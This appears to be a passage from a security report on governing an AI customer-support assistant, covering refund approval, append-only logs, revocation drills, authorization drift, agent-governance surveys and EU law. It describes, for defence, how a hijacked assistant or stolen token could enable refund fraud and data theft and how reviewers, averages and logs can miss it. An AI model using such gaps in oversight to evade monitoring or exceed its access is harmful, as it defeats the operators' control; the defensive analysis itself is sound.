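A human reviewer can catch problems that no rule anticipates, such as a ticket that describes a broken lamp but asks for a refund on a whole kitchen. Reviewers also notice when several tickets repeat the same odd story, even if each would pass on its own. The Five Eyes agencies recommend requiring human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, and say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

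But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests that annoy them. Even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters. They base the warning about tiredness on general research into fatigue and notifications, which doesn't measure how many bad refunds a reviewer would miss.

The number of refunds alone makes it a problem to check each one. If a check takes two minutes, 60 a day take two hours. At 30 euros an hour, this costs about 22,000 euros a year, as much as the assistant's ordinary refund mistakes. If one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, the reviewer sees a fraudulent one about every 17 days, and it's hard to stay alert for something that rare.

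Approval works better for a few important cases. Checking ten large or unusual refunds a day takes 20 minutes and costs about 3,700 euros a year. A fraudster may learn to ask for smaller amounts, but the daily limit still applies.

The reviewer's screen should show the order, the price and earlier refunds directly from the database, because an attacker may have influenced the model's summary. The company can also occasionally insert invented fraud cases to measure how many the reviewer catches.

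### Logging, revocation and rollback

The Five Eyes guide recommends that agents have no write access to their own logs. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) goes further and doesn't let agents change anything directly. An agent proposes a change, and ordinary software checks the proposal, records it in an append-only log, and carries it out. Replaying the log rebuilds the system's state, and a hash shows whether it matches the live state.

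This adds fairly little overhead. Dos Santos Filho estimates an extra 200 to 500 tokens (pieces of text, not access keys) per model call and less than a second per logged event. He tried the design on two small software projects, one of them unfinished, and didn't test it against attackers.

Replay can restore a case note or an altered instruction, but it can't bring back a sent email or a payment. The company can make refunds reversible by holding them for 24 hours, though honest customers then get their money a day later. If fraudulent refunds reach the limit of 5,000 euros a day and the company notices after three days, it can cancel the last day's refunds and lose 10,000 euros instead of 15,000.

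Staff need to practice revoking the assistant's access. Whoever is on duty should be able to cancel its tokens, stop its payments and send its tickets to employees without waiting for a manager. A trial on a quiet day will show how long this takes and which tokens were missed. False alarms will sometimes take the assistant offline unnecessarily, but an hour of slow support does much less harm than a day of fraud.

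### The Five Eyes advice on low-risk tasks

The Five Eyes agencies also advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

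Taken literally, the advice rules out the support assistant, which reads personal data and pays out money. The best argument against it is that it excludes much of the work most worth automating. Suppose 400 of the assistant's 1,000 daily conversations are general questions and 600 involve a customer's account. Having employees handle those 600, at five minutes each, would cost about 550,000 euros a year. Employees also bring risk, because they make mistakes and thieves steal their passwords.

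The advice also seems to treat sensitivity as a property of the task, but the risk depends as much on the controls. An assistant that can open only one customer's record and refund only the original card may be safer than a research agent that handles no sensitive data but can browse any website and send email.

The agencies have reasons to be cautious. They write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where a rare failure can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. They also point out that methods for testing agents are still immature. A company can calculate what an agent saves much more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster, so it will tend to expand its use of agents too soon. The guide still allows for wider use. It recommends deploying agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as the evidence improves and less after a failure.

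The advice against broad access is sound, since few tasks need it. The restriction to low-risk tasks makes more sense if it refers to the risk that remains after the controls are in place. A company could then justify wider use by showing that ordinary software limits the worst case to harm that it and its customers could bear, and that the company can undo or delay the most serious actions.

It would also need a good record from a more limited stage. The support assistant could start by drafting refunds for employees to approve. At 60 a day, it would produce 3,000 drafts in 50 days. If employees found no errors in them, the company could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. The company would still have to test the assistant separately against attacks.

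### A plan for the support assistant

The budget assumed a 10% yearly chance that someone steals all the customer records. For this plan, suppose 3 of those 10 percentage points come from the assistant and its service account, 2 from the tool that summarises complaints, and 5 from everything else, such as administrators' accounts. The table ranks the controls by how much expected loss they prevent per euro spent. The costs are invented.

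| Order | Control | Expected loss prevented per year | First-year cost | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow the summary tool's token and revoke the 20 unneeded connections | 175,000 | 2,000 | No summaries of older tickets |
| 2 | Delete old tickets and logs | 45,000 | 5,000 | No access to old cases |
| 3 | Enforce refund rules and a daily limit of 5,000 euros in the payment system | 115,000 | 15,000 | Waits on busy days |
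| 4 | Give the assistant a token for one customer at a time | 290,000 | 80,000 | Customers have to log in |
| 5 | Log every action and watch for unusual refunds | 15,000 | 5,000 | False alarms |
| 6 | Have employees approve large or unusual refunds | 9,000 | 4,000 | Some refunds take longer |

The second row covers the 30,000 former customers who appear only in old tickets, whom the earlier loss estimate left out. The fourth row assumes that a thief could still collect tokens for up to 2,000 customers with open tickets. Logging matters because a fraudster could stay under the daily limit by taking only the 1,400 euros that honest refunds leave unused. He would collect 42,000 euros in a month, but only 4,200 if somebody noticed within three days. The last row assumes that large refunds account for half the cost of ordinary mistakes and that reviewers catch 80% of them.

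The fixed form for tickets isn't in the plan. Once the first four steps are in place, it would prevent only a few thousand euros of expected loss a year, so it's worth adding only if developers are rebuilding the assistant anyway. It would be much more valuable to a company that couldn't restrict access to one customer at a time.

The first three steps might take days, while the fourth could take months. Until that step is finished, the assistant should only draft replies and refunds, using the login of the employee who checks them. With that login, it can reach 2,000 records instead of 200,000.

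The plan doesn't reduce the 5% chance of theft by other routes, which has an expected cost of 500,000 euros a year. The earlier value of 522,000 euros for restricting access was based on covering every route, so the company shouldn't expect the assistant's new tokens alone to save that much. The Gordon-Loeb formula used for the budget gives a best extra spend of about 124,000 euros a year on the remaining routes.

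If the company can't build the fourth step, perhaps because its database can't limit a request to one customer, it shouldn't give the assistant access to accounts, because someone who took control of the assistant could then cause a loss larger than the company's reserves. The same applies to any system that could cause a loss its owner couldn't survive, counting only the limits that ordinary software enforces. An assistant that fails this test could still answer general questions from the help articles, without access to customer records or a refund tool.

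## Checking that the protection still fits the system

The plan leaves the support assistant with tokens for one customer at a time, a refund limit of 5,000 euros a day and a log that covers 90 days. These protections suit the assistant as it was on the day of the review. Staff will keep changing it, usually for good reasons, and the company has to notice when those changes together change the risk.

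### How a sound assessment goes out of date

Suppose four things happen over the next year. Before a January sale, a manager raises the refund limit to 20,000 euros a day so that customers don't have to wait, and nobody lowers it again. The marketing team connects its database so that the assistant can answer questions about offers, using a token that can read 60,000 customer records. A developer turns off the deletion of old conversations while looking for a bug. A new stock-ordering agent starts using the assistant's case notes to decide which products are faulty.

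Three days of refund fraud could now cost 60,000 euros instead of 15,000. Someone who steals the marketing token now gets 60,000 records instead of the 2,000 the plan allowed for. At 50 euros a record, the loss rises from 100,000 euros to 3 million. If deletion stays off for a year, the log grows from 90,000 conversations to 455,000. A false ticket can now also affect what the company buys.

Exposure can also grow without anyone changing the system's permissions. The plan assumed that a thief could collect tokens for the 2,000 customers with open tickets. If a backlog raises that number to 5,000, the thief can reach 5,000 records.

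Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, uses the term *authorization drift* for access that outlasts its purpose. Kolhe, who works on agent security at Okta, imagines an auditor asking about an agent that read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee behind it had left on day 30. The token's 90-day validity explains why the request worked, but not why the agent still had access.

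The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. These checks find unknown agents but miss a known agent whose privileges have grown. The agencies therefore also recommend logging every change of privileges and auditing the changes for drift.

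### When to reassess

These events should trigger a fresh look at the assistant:

- Someone adds a tool, connector or data source, or a supplier starts sharing data with another company.
- Someone widens a permission or raises a limit, even temporarily.
- Another agent or team begins to rely on the assistant's output.
- The model, its instructions or its safeguards change.
- The stored data or the number of open tickets passes a set threshold, or someone changes how long the company keeps data.
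- The assistant's owner leaves, or a task it had access for ends.
- The assistant or a supplier suffers an incident, or researchers publish an attack on a similar product.
- The company starts using the assistant for a new purpose.

A full review after each of these changes would take so much time that staff might stop reporting them. For most of them, the owner can update the inventory and recalculate the worst case in an hour. The higher refund limit needs only this short check and an expiry date that the payment system enforces. The marketing connector needs a full review before anyone switches it on, because it raises the possible loss above the 1 million euro threshold for the top tier. Small changes can add up without any of them triggering a full review, so the company should also recount everything each quarter.

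### Measures a reviewer can ask for

Five measures show most of this drift, but each can improve while the risk grows.

| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records reachable per agent | A count made with each agent's own credential | New small agents pull down the average |
| Share of permissions used in the last 90 days | Permissions used, divided by permissions granted | One broad permission replaces many narrow ones |
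| Irreversible actions available | A list with the most each action can do in a day | A limit rises while the number of actions stays the same |
| Time to revoke all access | Minutes from the decision until the last token fails | Staff time only the main token |
| Time to restore instructions and data | Hours until everything matches an approved copy | The copy already contains the attacker's change |

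The reviewer should compare the number of reachable records with the number in the loss estimate, and ask for the most records any one agent can reach as well as the average per agent. If a company has one agent that reaches 200,000 records and adds nine that reach 1,000 each, the average falls from 200,000 to 20,900, although an attacker can reach at least as much as before. If several agents share a credential, the reviewer should count everything that credential gives access to.

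If an assistant uses only a small share of its permissions, some can usually be removed, but the owner should first check whether any are needed for a yearly task. If the assistant has used 8 of its 20 permissions, removing the other 12 raises the share from 40% to 100%. Replacing all 20 with a single permission to do everything also raises it to 100%. A sudden rise can be a bad sign, because an intruder who tries unused permissions makes them count as used.

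The system can have some irreversible actions, since nobody can recall a reply once a customer has read it. But ordinary software should enforce a limit or delay on each one. The reviewer should also check that supposedly reversible actions can be reversed in practice. For example, a 24-hour hold on refunds does little over a weekend if nobody looks at them until Monday.

The token that takes longest to revoke matters most. If nine tokens take two minutes to revoke and the tenth takes three days, the median revocation time is two minutes, but a thief with the tenth token can use it for three days. Revoking every token within ten minutes could stop a long refund fraud, but not a three-minute export like the one at Cloudflare.

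Restoration time is of little use as a measure without the age of the oldest clean copy. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices an altered refund policy for 45 days, every remaining backup contains the altered version, even if staff can restore one in five minutes.

IDC suggests that technology chiefs report three numbers each month: the share of agents that can change data, the share of critical workflows that need human approval, and the minutes needed to disable an agent, model or connector. These are easy to collect, but shares, like averages, can mislead. A company can halve the share of agents that can change data just by adding read-only agents. The approval figure also doesn't show whether reviewers check each request carefully or click "yes" every time.

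### An exercise with one stolen credential

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and IDC recommends an incident plan with a working kill switch. Neither describes a drill, but the following one would suit the support assistant.

A week beforehand, the organiser secretly uses one of the assistant's credentials to look up nine invented customers and pay an unusual refund to the company's own card. She also changes one sentence of the refund policy in a test copy of the assistant. On the day, she tells whoever is on duty that a stranger has had the credential for a week. The developer who built the assistant doesn't take part, because a real incident may happen while he is on holiday. The team then has to do the following, in this order:

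1. Suspend refunds and revoke the credential, along with every token issued through it, without waiting for a manager.
2. Try the old credential on every system that accepted it, and show that each request fails.
3. Copy the logs and the assistant's memory before anyone shuts down or rebuilds a server.
4. State what the credential could reach, then use the logs to show what the stranger did with it. The team should find all ten planted actions.
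5. List the people and agents that relied on the assistant's output that week, and hold any decisions that may be wrong.
6. Restore the instructions, memory and retrieval store in the test copy, and find the changed sentence.
7. Decide whom to tell. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

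Containment comes first because a thief can keep using the credential while the team investigates. The clearest sign of failure is an old token that still works. Other bad signs are a log that shows only "service account", two employees who give different counts of the reachable records, and a revocation that has to wait for a supplier's help desk. A team that stops after the second step has kept the thief out but doesn't know what he took or changed.

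The exercise also shows whether the company can manage without the assistant. At five minutes each, 1,000 conversations a day would take employees 83 hours, which is a full day's work for about ten people. If the company can't spare them, whoever is on duty may hesitate to switch the assistant off. The company should decide in advance which tickets can wait.

Most of the exercise doesn't test detection, because the organiser announces the theft, but the planted refund does to some extent. If nobody noticed it during the week, the loss estimate shouldn't be based on someone stopping a fraud within three days. At 5,000 euros a day, a fraud that runs for a full week costs 35,000 euros, compared with 15,000 for three days.

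### How many organisations can do this

Surveys suggest that many organisations would struggle with such an exercise. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers senior security executives in six countries. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran several similar surveys of IT and security staff. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports one that the vendor Aembit paid for. The Alliance ran another for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and an earlier one for Strata Identity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

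| Survey | Sample | Finding and tracing agents | Removing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 306 executives, completed June 2026 | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents | 26% can revoke access within minutes, 5% can't identify or stop a rogue agent |
| Baron | 228 responses, January 2026 | 32% can very clearly tell agents' actions from people's | 29% are very confident of rapid revocation, 7% have no clear way to revoke |
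| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 responses, January 2026 | 82% found unknown agents in the past year | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata Identity | 285 responses, September and October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time registry | Not reported |

In the Token Security survey, 68% of organisations claimed strong visibility of their agents and 82% had found agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have done both. Finding unknown agents is partly a good sign, though, because a company that never looks won't find any.

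Registry use is a little better than the 21% figure suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that another 32% of organisations in the Strata survey kept records that weren't updated in real time, and only 8% had no registry at all. Ownership looks weaker. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey of 445 people for the vendor Zenity, only 15% said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

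These surveys are decent evidence that the problem is widespread, but they don't reliably measure its exact size. The sponsors sell tools for controlling agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's sponsors helped write the questions. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and nothing suggests that the respondents were chosen at random. Their answers also reflect what they believed they could do, not measured revocation times.

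Okta's finding that advanced organisations revoke access faster needs particular caution, because Okta defines "advanced" partly as having automated, real-time access controls. That makes the finding nearly true by definition. Even so, only half of this group could revoke an agent's access within minutes. Okta also says that 55% of all organisations can do so within hours, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the 26% who need only minutes. If it does, 45% take longer or can't do it at all; if not, the figure is 19%.

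A third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials. A reviewer can find this out for one company in an afternoon, and the answer is more useful than an industry average.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main security duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An assistant that answers shoppers and pays small refunds probably isn't high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants' CVs normally would be. The company should record why it considers its assistant high-risk or not, because that could change if it later uses the assistant to decide who may buy on credit.

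Article 15 covers how a high-risk system is built. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text, which requires the system's security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance throughout its life. This duty falls mainly on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cover a company that builds a system for its own use under its own name, so such a company can have both sets of duties.

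The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk covered by the Act, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so a company with a high-risk system couldn't simply copy the support assistant's 90-day limit.

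None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advised companies to plan for that date unless the law changed. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, which is another reason to keep a record of changes. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

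The GDPR already applies to the support assistant because the assistant handles customers' personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures and the possible harm to people. It mentions being able to restore data promptly after an incident and regularly testing whether the protection works. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

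Neither law sets a budget or a percentage. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which resembles the expected loss used here. But both laws address harm to people, while the company counted only its own losses when it set its budget. Including 20 euros of harm per customer raised the best yearly spend by 58,000 euros. Article 32 doesn't require the company to spend that amount, but a security plan that ignores what customers would lose is hard to defend under it.

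### The evidence file

An outside reviewer should be able to check the assessment without relying on the memory of the people who built the assistant. IAPP stresses evidence of how a company uses, monitors and logs each system and how staff escalate problems. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* gives examples of technical proof, including penetration tests, vulnerability scans and alerts for unusual behaviour. For the support assistant, the file should contain:

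| Document | What it should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data and action inventories | Counts made with the assistant's credentials, with dates | Figures copied from the design document |
| List of suppliers and tokens | An owner, purpose, scope and expiry date for each | An owner who has left |
| Loss estimate | Ranges, sources and the worst case | One exact figure |
| Settings of the controls | The refund limit and access rules as they run now | A policy document without the settings |
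| Test reports | The model version, the number of attack techniques and the failures | Only successful results |
| Record of the last exercise | Times, planted actions missed and repairs | No problems found |
| Change log | Each trigger and what the company decided | No entries for six months |
| Statement of residual risk | The remaining risk and the manager who accepted it | A signature from someone who can't change the budget |
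| Legal note | Why the assistant isn't high-risk, and how its security meets Article 32 | The old date of August 2026 |

This company's residual risk includes the chance that someone steals all the customer records by another route, which is 5% a year minus any reduction from further prevention. An attacker could also use the file to find the company's weaknesses, so few people should have access to it.

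A complete file can still be wrong, so the reviewer should test parts of it. One good test is to pick a refund from 45 days ago and ask who requested it, which permission the assistant used, and which versions of the model and instructions were running. Another is to choose a token from the list and watch an employee revoke it.
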